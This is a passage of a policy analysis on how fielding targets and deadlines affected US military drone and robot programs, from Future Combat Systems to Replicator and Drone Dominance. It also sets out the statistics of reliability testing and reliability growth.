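Soldiers tested the equipment at Fort Bliss, Texas, in August and September 2009, when a company used it in four 96-hour mock operations. In *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)*, the operational test office (DOT&E) judged that none of the systems performed well enough for combat. The sensors gave poor images and failed often. The robot could inspect a building or a suspected bomb from a distance, but its radio range was too short. The drone flew well when it worked, but it averaged 1.5 hours between system aborts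 (failures that make the system unusable), against a requirement of 23 hours.

On December 24, 2009, the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved a limited first run, called low-rate production, of enough equipment for one brigade. GAO notes that the Pentagon had acknowledged that the systems were "immature, unreliable, and not performing as required". The Pentagon attached conditions to the approval, including reviews of the Army's progress on reliability. Government Executive's *Report reveals trouble with new Army combat systems* (2010) described the test office's findings in January, after the Army had received approval.

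The decision had some justification. Defense Media Network's *The Army's Way Ahead* reports that Army representatives said soldiers would use this first set in the main operational test in fiscal 2011. Such a test requires building equipment that resembles what units will receive. Boeing, the main contractor, defended the method as "test, fix, test". In a statement quoted in *Army's New Mod Plan Under Fire* (2010), it said that the program had already made more than 95 percent of the hardware and software changes recommended after the 2009 test.

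The Army planned to field the first brigade set of the equipment in fiscal 2011 and to equip more brigades afterwards. Shephard Media reported that the first soldiers to use it would be in Afghanistan in 2012. GAO recommended that the Army fix the reliability problems before fielding any of it or buying more.

The Army did try to fix them. The program made more than 160 improvements, and developers tested the results in July 2010. In September an infantry battalion tried the equipment in three more 96-hour operations at White Sands, New Mexico. DOT&E published these average hours between system aborts:

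| System | Required | Soldiers' test, 2009 | Developers' test, July 2010 | Soldiers' test, September 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone | 23 | 1.5 | 107 | 3.11 |
| Network kit | 112 | 33 | 79 | 79 |
| Sensors for open ground | 127 | Poor | 595 | 308 |
| Sensors for buildings | 105 | Poor | 503 | 157 |

The drone achieved more than four times the required reliability when developers operated it, but less than a seventh of the requirement when soldiers operated it two months later. A full flight lasted 40 minutes. If failures came at a steady rate and the hours in the reliability figures were flying hours, soldiers would have had to abort about one full flight in five, compared with about one in 35 for a drone that met the requirement.

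DOT&E recorded 19 aborts in that test and traced four of them to fuelling. Each of the four coincided with a crash. The drone had no fuel gauge, so the operator estimated how much fuel was in the tank and typed the number into the controller, which calculated what remained during the flight. If the estimate was wrong, the drone could run out of fuel without warning. Developers who know their machine well can easily miss this sort of flaw. The Army had also intended the soldiers to carry the drone in a backpack, but they never did because it was too heavy and bulky.

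The sensors, by contrast, comfortably met their reliability requirements in September and would have passed if reliability had been the only target. But DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Unattended Ground Sensors (UGS)* describes their pictures as often dark, blurry and unusable, and they gave the battalion little useful intelligence. According to DOT&E, the sensors and drones collected about 4,000 images, but the network kit, which was supposed to send such images up to commanders, forwarded only five to higher headquarters.

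Only the small ground robot passed. Soldiers used it successfully on a range of missions, it met its reliability requirement, and the test office considered it fit to field. DOT&E's *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT) Small Unmanned Ground Vehicles (SUGV)* reports that it averaged 339 hours between aborts in the July test. It also had the strongest commercial roots of the systems. Defense Industry Daily's *BCTM/E-IBCT* traces its design to the PackBot, a popular robot that iRobot already sold. The drone was derived from an experimental DARPA aircraft.

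The Pentagon cancelled the missile launcher in May 2010, after the Army advised that it wasn't worth the cost. On February 3, 2011, it cancelled the whole infantry brigade program, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2011) records, but allowed limited development of the robot and the network kit to continue. GAO reported in 2011 that two of the systems had approval for additional production. The kit's survival is odd given its poor results, though the Army still wanted a network. In September 2011, Boeing also cancelled part of iRobot's order.

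This first batch of equipment is the part of FCS that best fits the suspected pattern, in which a target leads to premature reliance. The Pentagon set a date for the production decision and kept to it even though the soldiers' test had gone badly. Officials approved production knowing the equipment was unreliable, betting that the Army could fix it in time.

The early start failed for the drone, but the Pentagon required a second test and acted on the result. That kept the drone out of combat units, so nobody came to depend on it. The early start also wasted money on equipment that most brigades never received. It might have caused more harm if the Army had sent the first set straight to Afghanistan, a deployment the Army planned for only about a year after the Pentagon cancelled the program.

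### The Army's answer to GAO

In a written reply to GAO in March 2006, the Pentagon agreed with the intent of every recommendation but committed to little action. It would not limit its commitment to FCS. It promised regular reviews but refused to make the one planned for 2008 a formal decision on whether to continue the program. It described the program's strategy as "disciplined, yet agile" and pointed out that the Army would spin out technologies only as they matured.

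GAO objected that the program was being judged against its own benchmarks. The Pentagon had called the strategy viable even though the technology was immature, and GAO expected the benchmarks to loosen further as spending grew. Congress agreed with GAO and ordered a go/no-go review for 2009.

The Army's best technical argument was that moving a technology past TRL 6, to TRL 7 and beyond, was system integration rather than technology development, so its engineers stopped tracking technologies once they reached TRL 6. The argument had merit, since nobody can show that a new engine works in an FCS vehicle before the vehicle exists. GAO answered that designs tend to go wrong when a technology has to fit the available space, weight and power, so this work should happen before the main design review. GAO's concern was fair, because the vehicle designs had already grown by at least seven tons.

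FCS also failed the Pentagon's lower standard, which weakens the argument as a defense of the Army. That standard called for TRL 6 at the start of development, but the Army reinterpreted it to mean TRL 6 by the main design review, which it then postponed from 2006 to 2011.

Among the major programs GAO reviewed in 2006, development costs had risen by an average of 4.8 percent in those that began development with mature technologies and 34.9 percent in those that began with immature ones. This does not prove that immaturity caused the whole difference, since programs that start with immature technology probably also have harder goals. FCS, however, had harder goals than any of the programs in the comparison.

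The Army used simulation heavily to reduce its dependence on late tests. In its simulated battles, FCS brigades did as well as existing forces or better. GAO accepted simulation as a useful step, but the Institute for Defense Analyses cautioned that simulations of this kind almost certainly miss important aspects of how real equipment behaves. The Army official who presented the results agreed that nobody would know what FCS could do until soldiers tested actual hardware. He added that the Army might accept some parts that missed their minimum requirements if it badly needed them or they were better than the alternatives. A commander can make that choice sensibly only after someone has measured how far short the equipment falls.

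GAO praised the Army's decision to design all the vehicles around a common network, since earlier programs had built vehicles separately and tried to connect them afterwards. It also approved of the close involvement of soldiers and the attention to maintenance, which the Army had neglected with the Abrams tank. The early software arrived on time. But GAO objected to the order of the work. It proposed that the Army first develop the network and the hardest technologies as demonstrations, and only then commit to vehicles that could not work without them.

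### Whose deadline was it?

The Army chose 2010 for its first FCS brigade, five years before Congress's deadline for uncrewed ground vehicles, so that deadline can't explain the Army's haste. Francis attributed the overlapping schedule to the Army's choice of 2010 and its wish for momentum. His explanation doesn't include Congress's one-third goal.

The goal may have influenced what the Army built more than how fast it built it. Having to tell Congress how FCS would reach the one-third share gave officials a reason to include robots and keep them in the plan. More robots meant more software and more radio traffic. But robots and drones also suited the Army's own idea of finding the enemy first, so it might have wanted them even without the goal. When money ran short in 2007, the Army cut drones and protected the crewed vehicles. Those cuts didn't breach the goal for ground vehicles, but they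 don't suggest that the Army was trying hard to reduce its use of crewed systems.

To build a lighter force, the Army decided to keep the vehicles small enough for a C-130 to carry, which by GAO's account made their technologies vastly more difficult to develop and fit together. Heavier vehicles could have used more ordinary armour and relied less on sensors and on defences that shoot down incoming rockets. The weight limit therefore made the deadline harder to meet. With more time, the Army could have discovered that 20 tons was too little before it committed itself.

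The Army hired Boeing as "lead systems integrator", a contractor with unusual power to choose suppliers and define requirements, mostly because it didn't think it could run such a complex program by itself on the Chief of Staff's tight timetable. In April 2007 the Army announced that Boeing would also handle early production, about six years before the decision on whether to produce. This added to the pressure, because Boeing now had less reason to recommend waiting.

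A fixed ceiling on development money led the Army to cut systems and relax requirements, which made the program a little more realistic. But FCS took 65 percent of the money the Army requested for programs in full development in fiscal 2006, so a serious delay would have been very expensive. The budget calendar also forced early commitments, and would have done so even without a target for uncrewed vehicles. For example, Congress would receive the request for the first advance production money in February 2010, before the main design review could show whether the design was stable.

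Congress set one binding deadline in FCS, but it was for a crewed gun. From fiscal 2003 Congress required the Army to plan for and fund a new self-propelled cannon, and the 2008 appropriations act required eight prototypes by the end of that year and a fielded system by fiscal 2010. In response, the Army planned to build 18 early cannons before the armour, radios and rocket defences were mature. According to GAO, these cannons would not meet even the minimum FCS requirements, and the Army couldn't have sent them to war without significant modification. The Army intended to give them to a unit that trained with and evaluated new equipment.

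## How a target for numbers fielded changes what gets built

The 18 early cannons would have largely satisfied Congress, although they were unfit for war. A legislature can easily write a number and a date into law and later check whether the Army met them. Checking whether a weapon will work for the soldiers who receive it is much harder, and economists have a well-developed theory of what happens to work that is hard to check.

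### Why counting shifts effort

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control people's behaviour. The usual wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Soldiers tend to use only the robots that work, so the number in regular use is normally a fair sign of quality. If the Army orders its units to have 1,000 robots in service by a certain date, they will have 1,000, but that number will mostly reflect the order rather than the robots' quality.

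Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a more exact account in 1991. They considered a worker with two tasks, one easy for the employer to measure and one hard to measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, a bonus for the easily measured task draws effort away from the other, even if the worker is honest and hardworking.

Suppose a company has ten weeks before a delivery date. Each week of production yields 100 drones. Initially, 20 percent of the drones work, and each week spent finding and fixing faults raises that share by 8 percentage points.

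| Weeks on production | Weeks on faults | Drones delivered | Share that work | Working drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| 8 | 2 | 800 | 36% | 288 |
| 6 | 4 | 600 | 52% | 312 |
| 4 | 6 | 400 | 68% | 272 |

If the army pays for each drone delivered, the company earns most by spending all ten weeks on production. The army gets 1,000 drones, of which 200 work. It would have been better off with 600 drones, but an official with a target of 1,000 would have to report that as a failure. Raising the price per drone wouldn't help, because each week spent on faults would then cost the company more.

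One remedy is to pay only for drones that work, but the army then has to test them, and the result of a small test depends partly on luck. A company paid this way will want more money for taking the risk. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that if an employer can't measure an important task well, it should also weaken the reward for the task it can measure, sometimes to the point of paying a flat salary. Another remedy in their analysis is to give the two tasks to different people, which is an argument for having testers who aren't responsible for meeting delivery dates.

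The argument depends on the tasks competing with each other. If the company learned what was wrong with its drones by building them, a week of production would also raise the share of drones that work, and paying by the drone would do much less harm. Supporters of numerical targets generally believe that building and using drones does reveal their faults. Two recent American programs give some evidence on whether this is true.

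### Replicator

On August 28, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough that a force accepts losing many of them. The initiative, called Replicator, could include systems for land, sea, air or space.

The Pentagon wanted large numbers of inexpensive machines to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). An enemy would have trouble destroying a force spread over so many machines, and might have to shoot down drones with interceptors that cost far more. Officials had watched Ukraine use cheap systems, as many as 10,000 a month by observers' estimates, against Russia's larger army.

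The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other purposes in fiscal 2023, received $200 million in fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025. It has named only some of the systems it chose. These include the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that can circle while its operator looks for a target, and three types of drone, among them a version of Anduril's Altius. Seven companies were to supply software to control the machines and help them work together.

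The Pentagon had fielded hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline. This figure comes largely from T.S. Allen, who ran the first part of Replicator until early that summer. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative*, Allen said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract and still coming off the assembly line.

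By contrast, Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a sympathetic study from September 2025, cites a report that Replicator was on track to deliver the planned quantity. The report came from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon and was in charge of the program. Outsiders can't verify this because the exact target is secret. The Washington Times (2025) found that even some executives with Replicator contracts did not know the number.

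There is less public information about the systems' quality than about their quantity. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the chosen systems could fly far enough for a war in the Pacific and cope with the weather there. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) examined whether the first batch met the needs of the American command in that region, but its public entry contains only the title and a notice that the report is classified and has no redacted version.

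Some of the problems became public anyway. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet critical of American military policy, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that some systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to make in the numbers needed. Some were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct large numbers of different drones in an attack, which was central to the plan.

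The choice of unfinished products doesn't fit the simplest version of the multitask argument. Officials who cared only about the count would have bought a simple drone that was already being made by the thousand. Some choices looked like this, such as the Switchblade, which Ukraine was already using. But the Defense Innovation Unit also wanted to bring new companies into the defence business, and some people in the industry told The Washington Times that this was why it picked firms that had only prototypes.

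Several of the newspaper's sources also blamed the Pentagon's buying process, which they thought made it nearly impossible to get from contract to delivery in two years. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, had told Congress much the same in October 2023, two months after the announcement. A former official said that the Trump administration treated Replicator as a leftover from its predecessor and gave it very low priority. Wildfires in California were also said to have disrupted factories. Any of these could explain a shortfall in numbers, but not why some of the systems were unreliable.

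Replicator's defenders say that meeting the number was never its only purpose. They argue that the program succeeded because it showed the Pentagon how to buy new technology quickly, and they see the drive for "speed and volume" under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as proof that the Pentagon learned the lesson. One former official described the Defense Innovation Unit's purpose as making "lots of little bets". Warner's defenders argued similarly for the one-third goal. The argument may be correct in both cases, but it lets a program miss its target and still be called a success.

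There is no public sign that anyone came to depend on Replicator's drones too early. The Pentagon said it planned to keep its expensive weapons and supplement them with the drones. Dependence would most plausibly come from the "hellscape" that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, wants to create by filling the area around Taiwan with drones. If a war plan required thousands of drones and only hundreds existed, the plan would fail even if every drone worked.

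### Drone Dominance

In the summer of 2025, Hegseth set a more demanding target, ordering the services to equip every squad (about nine soldiers in the Army) with small attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026. The Drone Dominance Program, which followed, is a two-year, $1.1 billion effort. Its drones carry a warhead into the target and are destroyed in the strike.

The Department of War (the Pentagon) says on the Drone Dominance Program's website that it intends to "purchase" over 200,000 drones by 2027. The department's June 2026 *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* says it intends to "field" them by then. The difference matters because the military can order many more drones than it fields. Replicator had thousands on contract but only hundreds in soldiers' hands.

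The program buys drones in four phases. Each begins with a competition called a Gauntlet, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. The companies that score best get orders. Officials plan to buy 30,000 drones in the first phase and as many as 150,000 in a later one, with the price falling from $5,000 to about $3,000 each. Travis Metz, who leads the program, said in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that the first phase felt "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards.

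In the first Gauntlet, about 100 operators, mostly from the Army, the Marines and special operations forces, each had two hours of training. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, they had to find and hit a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, then attack at shorter range in an urban setting. Evaluators scored accuracy and speed. The operators also rated whether each drone was ready for battle.

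Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports how the second one compared:

| | First Gauntlet, February–March 2026 | Second Gauntlet, late summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | About 800 | 1,858 |
| Long-distance result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 platforms tested at long distance reached 15 km |
| Flying test to get in | None | Yes, with at least 10 km for the long-range contest |
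| Jamming and night flying | Not tested | Planned for both |
| Drones ordered or planned | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |

Some of this apparently very fast progress is surely real, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Officials gave the first as a share of drones and the second as a count of platforms, meaning types of drone. A platform can "make it" to 15 kilometres even if several of its drones crash on the way. The entrants also differed, because every company in the first Gauntlet had to attempt both the long-range and the close-range mission, whereas companies in the second could choose one. Companies in the second long-range contest had also already passed a qualifying event that required a flight of at least 10 kilometres, which eliminated the weakest drones.

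### Deliveries so far

The figure of 30,000 for the first order was also too high. Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* reported in June that the program's website listed 20,000. On August 25, the website showed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Roblin (2026), *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. More than five months had passed since the Gauntlet ended, about the time the contracts allowed for full delivery, but only three of the 11 companies had finished, and the deadline for equipping every squad was five weeks away.

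Roblin thinks the likely cause is a shortage of parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with many kinds of Chinese components, and manufacturers elsewhere don't make enough motors, batteries and chips to replace them. Officials knew this beforehand and intended the orders to create a shortage so that suppliers would have a reason to build factories.

The website marked every drone delivered by three of the companies as "pending inspection". One of the three was Skycutter, which had won the first Gauntlet. Roblin says inspectors may have found problems with the components, or the delay may be bureaucratic. A person following the program can look up how many drones each company has shipped, but not how many work.

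Hegseth has meanwhile raised the numbers. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that year and millions in later years. He asked for about $50 billion on top of a $53.6 billion budget request for fiscal 2027.

### What the contracts reward

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions (RFS) in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), which companies answered to enter the second phase, shows how the Pentagon tried to avoid paying for numbers alone. The scoring covers strike accuracy, speed, performance under jamming, and how much attention the drone needs from its operator. Soldiers fly the drones in scenarios that the companies don't know in advance. Each company also has to build and deliver 120 drones before the Gauntlet, so it can't win with a few handmade models.

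Once a company has won, the Pentagon pays it a fixed price of $4,500 for each long-range drone and $3,500 for each close-range one if it delivers within five months. If delivery takes between five and eight months, the Pentagon cuts the payment by 20 percent. After eight months, the Pentagon may cancel whatever is left.

Suppose the first-place company, with an order for 8,000 long-range drones, discovers a fault when it has 4,000 left to deliver. If fixing it makes them late, the company loses $900 on each, or $3.6 million, before counting the cut in payment for munitions. If it ships them on time with the fault, it loses money only if an inspector catches the fault or if soldiers complain and the complaint affects a later order. Either could happen, because the Pentagon inspects deliveries and may consider a company's past performance. But only the penalty for lateness is certain, which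 is the situation Holmström and Milgrom described.

Inside Unmanned Systems explains that the delivery terms are meant to keep the pursuit of perfection from getting in the way of "good enough". That is a reasonable aim for a drone that will fly once, but somebody has to know what good enough is and check that the drones leaving the factory in month four meet it, as well as the ones in the competition. The Pentagon's operational test office, which might otherwise do some of this, is short of staff.

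The headline count also doesn't show how many drones have the munitions they need to be weapons. In the second phase, companies must supply at least 60 percent of their drones with a complete set of munitions equipment, and a quarter of those sets contain a training payload. An order of 60,000 "lethal drones" could therefore include as few as 27,000 with live warheads. This is sensible because soldiers need drones to practise with.

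In a larger example, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it had delivered over 25,000 autonomous and counter-drone systems to American forces in the Middle East that year (Seapower Magazine, *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR*, 2026). Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) shows that more than 24,000 of these were equipment for defending against drones, about 1,300 were attack drones, and about 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines. This breakdown was public, but the total is of little use for judging how far the military has moved toward autonomy.

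### How autonomous these drones are

Like the Reaper, most of the drones in the first phase have very little autonomy. They are first-person-view drones, which a soldier steers using live video from the drone's camera.

The Department of War calls the drones "artificial intelligence-enabled", but the request for the second phase lists autonomous features only as optional ones that might help a company win. Examples include software that keeps tracking a target after the operator picks it, or that continues the mission after the radio link fails. According to the request, drones with such features are expected to do better than purely manual ones.

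Skycutter, which won the first Gauntlet, dealt with the problem of radio links more simply. Its drone unrolls about 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable behind it, and the pilot steers through the cable. Jamming can't interrupt that connection, so the drone doesn't need to make its own decisions when the radio fails. The cable can snag, and it adds weight and cost.

The Pentagon could reach 200,000 drones this way without relying on autonomy. If those drones disappoint, the reason is more likely to be batteries, motors or pilot training than bad decisions by software. That may change, because officials want more autonomy in the later phases, partly so that one soldier can control several drones. The request for the third phase came out on September 28, 2026. NSTXL, the consortium that handles the applications, lists a software safety program for armed drones among that phase's attachments on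 its *Drone Dominance* page.

### The case for fielding early

The people who set these targets have good arguments, and some of them answer the multitask problem directly.

The argument for fielding drones in large numbers starts with price. A long-range drone and its munition together cost $7,750 in the second phase. If each drone has an independent one-in-four chance of hitting its target, eight drones have about a 90 percent chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.75⁸), for $62,000. A commander might well prefer them to a more reliable missile that costs several times as much, and the drones don't have to be perfected first.

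Expensive aircraft are vulnerable too. The Air Force lost dozens of Reapers in the 2026 war with Iran and now wants large numbers of a cheaper successor much sooner than it had planned, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

Another argument is that soldiers using a machine find faults that its developers miss. The small drone from Future Combat Systems worked well for its developers but kept running out of fuel when soldiers used it. The military can learn even more from combat. In December 2025, the United States announced that it had sent a squadron of LUCAS drones, cheap attack drones copied from the Iranian Shahed-136, to the Middle East. American forces used LUCAS against Iran less than three months later (Simkins, 2026, *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*). Combat use doesn't show how often the drone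 hit anything, but the military can now find out under conditions no test range can copy.

In an Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, a unit with 42 drones got only four into the air because of weak batteries, radio interference and trouble generating power, according to the trade publication DroneXL (2026). Yet 18 soldiers using those four drones accounted for nearly half of all the mortar targeting in the eight-day mock battle. DroneXL concludes that the drones work and that the Army has to fix the supplies that support them. A laboratory test of a single drone probably would not have shown how useful the drones were or that the unit would run short of power.

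Delay can also lead to deaths, because a soldier without a drone may have to look around the corner in person. Suppose a new drone has an even chance of being good, and a good one would save four lives a month. Testing it for a year before anyone uses it would then lead to 24 more deaths on average. This is a strong argument for fielding early as long as soldiers keep their old weapons. But if the army takes those weapons away, and a bad drone then causes six more deaths a month, fielding early loses an average of 12 more lives than it saves over the year.

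GAO, which had criticised the Army for rushing Future Combat Systems, has criticised the Navy for moving too slowly on robotic systems. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), a public version of a classified report from March 2025, found that the Navy had worked on such systems for decades but had turned few into actual programs. After interviewing more than 200 officials, GAO blamed frequent leadership changes and a budget process in which robots compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers and usually get what is left over.

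The Navy had also fixed its requirements too early. It decided at the outset exactly what its largest uncrewed ship and its largest uncrewed submarine had to do, then spent years trying to build them. GAO recommended that the Navy develop such systems in short rounds, as leading companies do, and revise the requirements after each round based on how the machines had performed. GAO also praised the Navy's growing use of experiments. The Navy agreed with the recommendations and has since put its robotic programs under a single executive.

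GAO's two criticisms are consistent, because in both cases it objected to large commitments made before anyone had learned what was feasible. The Navy report supports early use, as do the arguments about low cost, learning and lives, but it doesn't recommend a target number of vessels by a certain date. An armed force can start using drones early without promising to have 200,000 of them.

The best argument for a numerical target is that it gives manufacturers a reason to expand production. A company that makes motors will not build a new production line for an order of 500, and without the line each motor stays expensive. The Pentagon therefore announced quantities and prices in advance, which economists call an advance market commitment. The companies carry the risk of developing and making the drones, according to an earlier request quoted by DefenseScoop, but in return they know that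 a large buyer exists. A quiet plan to experiment could not give them that assurance. The results are mixed so far. Neros, an American company, delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and won a bonus order for 2,000 more, while most of its competitors were still waiting for parts.

### Where the case holds

The case is strongest for something like Drone Dominance as its designers describe it. The drones are cheap, a better model can replace a bad one within months, and the largest orders come last. If the first 22,320 turn out badly, the Pentagon will have wasted about $100 million, a small loss compared with Future Combat Systems. Squads that receive a bad drone still have their rifles and can call for artillery.

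Buying in stages helps only if officials can learn from one order before placing the next. The Pentagon issued its request for the second phase in the spring of 2026 but didn't accept the first drones from phase one until June. The second phase could therefore draw on the first Gauntlet, but very little on units' experience with the drones bought in phase one. The third phase could draw on a few months of that experience. If officials speed up the orders to reach 200,000 in time, they will have to make the largest purchases with the least feedback, and they will learn less from production than the argument assumes.

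The calculation behind cheap mass is also wrong when drones fail for the same reason. Suppose that, in the eight-drone example, the enemy can jam every drone of that type on one day in three. The chance of a hit falls from 90 to 60 percent, and sending 80 drones instead of eight would raise it only to about 67 percent. The 38 drones that stayed on the ground at Fort Irwin shared causes of this kind. Software errors are another shared cause, because every copy contains them. Buying more drones will therefore protect less against failure as the drones become more autonomous.

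Losing the machine may also be the least serious result of a failure. An armed drone's low price does not protect the soldiers who launched it if it turns back toward them. The Pentagon recognises this danger to some extent. It required the warheads in the second phase to pass a joint safety review before the Gauntlet, although a company could get a waiver instead.

The argument is weakest for large uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force plans to have 500 of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). These are jets designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force can't throw away a bad batch and order another six months later, as it could with a $4,500 drone. A fighter pilot may also enter defended airspace expecting the uncrewed jets to fly ahead and find the missiles. The Air Force has until 2032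 to learn whether they can do this, but what it learns will help only if it is willing to change the target of 500.

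## How much testing it takes to show that a system is reliable

The Air Force can find out by 2032 whether its uncrewed jets do what pilots need, but only if it flies them enough times. Statisticians can calculate fairly exactly how many flights that takes. Showing high reliability requires a large number of flights, regardless of the deadline.

### Counting flawless trials

A drone's reliability, R, is the probability that it completes a mission. If one mission doesn't affect the next, the probability of completing n in a row is Rⁿ. A drone with a reliability of 90 percent has a 35 percent chance of completing ten in a row, so completing ten in a row is weak evidence that a drone's reliability is above 90 percent.

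After 29 flawless missions, luck is a poor explanation, because a 90 percent drone would manage that less than 5 percent of the time. A tester who accepts this 5 percent risk has 95 percent confidence. For any confidence C, the tester sets Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the tester rounds n up to a whole number. Jose (2023), who calls this the success run theorem, gives 22 flawless trials for 90 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence the numbers are higher, and higher still if the tester allows one failure:

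| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials.

"95 percent confidence" means that a drone below the requirement would have failed the test at least 95 percent of the time. It does not mean a 95 percent chance that this particular drone is good enough, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. *Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration*, a Durham University thesis, includes that prior belief in the calculation and examines how it changes the number of trials. It also examines which number of trials minimises the total cost of testing and later failures.

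A zero-failure test is hard for good systems to pass, too. A drone with a reliability of exactly 99 percent has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it could fail no more than about once in 2,800 missions, a failure rate 28 times lower than the requirement allows.

For equipment that runs continuously, engineers usually specify an average time between failures, M. If failures come at a steady rate, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/M). That chance falls to 5 percent when T is about three times M. ReliaSoft, which makes software for reliability engineers, reaches the same result using the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. Testers can divide the hours among several machines if the machines don't wear out with age. Flying ten drones for seven hours each, for example, can't reveal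 a part that breaks after fifty hours.

It often takes less testing to show that a system is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. The small drone from Future Combat Systems had to average 23 hours between aborts, and showing that it met this requirement would have taken 69 hours of operation without an abort. In the soldiers' test of September 2010, it aborted 19 times, or once every 3.11 hours on average, which means that it operated for about 59 hours. Even with no aborts, the test would have been too short to show that the drone met its requirement. But it was easily long enough to show that the drone did not, because a drone that met the requirement would have aborted only two or three times in those 59 hours.

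Harper reports that 23 platforms flew 1,858 sorties in the second Drone Dominance trial, or about 80 each. Even a flawless record over 80 flights would show a reliability of only about 96 percent, and Harper gives no count of failures. Eighty flights are plenty for choosing a cheap attack drone, since a commander can send several, but far too few for detecting rare and dangerous faults. If a drone turned back toward its operator once in 1,000 flights, testers would have about an 8 percent chance of seeing it happen in 80.

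### What the trials have to resemble

The formula assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, that trials are independent, and that trial conditions match those in use. Real tests often break at least one of these assumptions.

A drone might complete 99.9 percent of its missions in calm weather but only half in strong wind. Where the wind is strong one day in five, its overall reliability would be about 90 percent. If testers flew it only on calm days, it would have a 74 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, and they would then report 99 percent reliability.

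Trials are not independent when the same factor affects all their outcomes. If soldiers fly 299 missions in one afternoon against the same jammer, they have tested the drone against jamming roughly once, although they have tested its motors and batteries 299 times.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure, preferably before the trials start. After the small drone's crashes from running out of fuel, for example, its developers could have blamed the soldiers and not counted the crashes, even though the lack of a fuel gauge would have caused the same crashes in a war.

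DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". The operational test office wants to fill the gaps with simulations, provided that testers keep checking them against physical tests, and to combine data from several test events. Combining data makes it easier to reach 299 trials, but the combined result is reliable only if the events are alike. The small drone did so much better with its developers than with soldiers that an average of the two results would not have described its performance with either group.

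### Finding and fixing faults before a date

So far we have assumed that the drone doesn't change during the test. But in development, engineers fix the faults they find, so reliability should rise as testing continues. They call this rise reliability growth.

In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a regular pattern in the failure records of several kinds of machine. The average time between failures rose as a power of the total testing time:

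M = M₁ × (T / T₁)^α

M₁ is the average after the first T₁ hours of testing, T is the total hours so far, and α is the growth exponent, which measures how effectively engineers find and remove faults. In the 1970s Larry Crow, a statistician at the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), gave the pattern a statistical basis. His Crow-AMSAA model treats failures as random events that become rarer as testing goes on, with an expected total proportional to T^(1−α). Engineers can use it to calculate how uncertain their estimates are.

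Doubling the time between failures multiplies the total testing by 2^(1/α), where α is the growth exponent. That is about ten times the testing for an exponent of 0.3, and four times for 0.5, which is very good. Reliability growth slows because common faults show up first and engineers fix them, while the remaining rare faults take longer to appear.

For example, a robot tested for 100 hours a month might average 10 hours between failures after the first month, with an exponent of 0.3. The required average is 20 hours.

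| Months of testing | Average hours between failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 15.2 |
| 6 | 17.1 |
| 10 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 24.6 |

If the program has a fixed fielding date and the prototype arrives four months late, the engineers have six months for testing instead of ten. The robot then reaches 17 hours, so losing 40 percent of the testing time lowers its reliability by only 15 percent. Deadlines do the most damage when they leave very little time for testing or when the design starts far below the required reliability.

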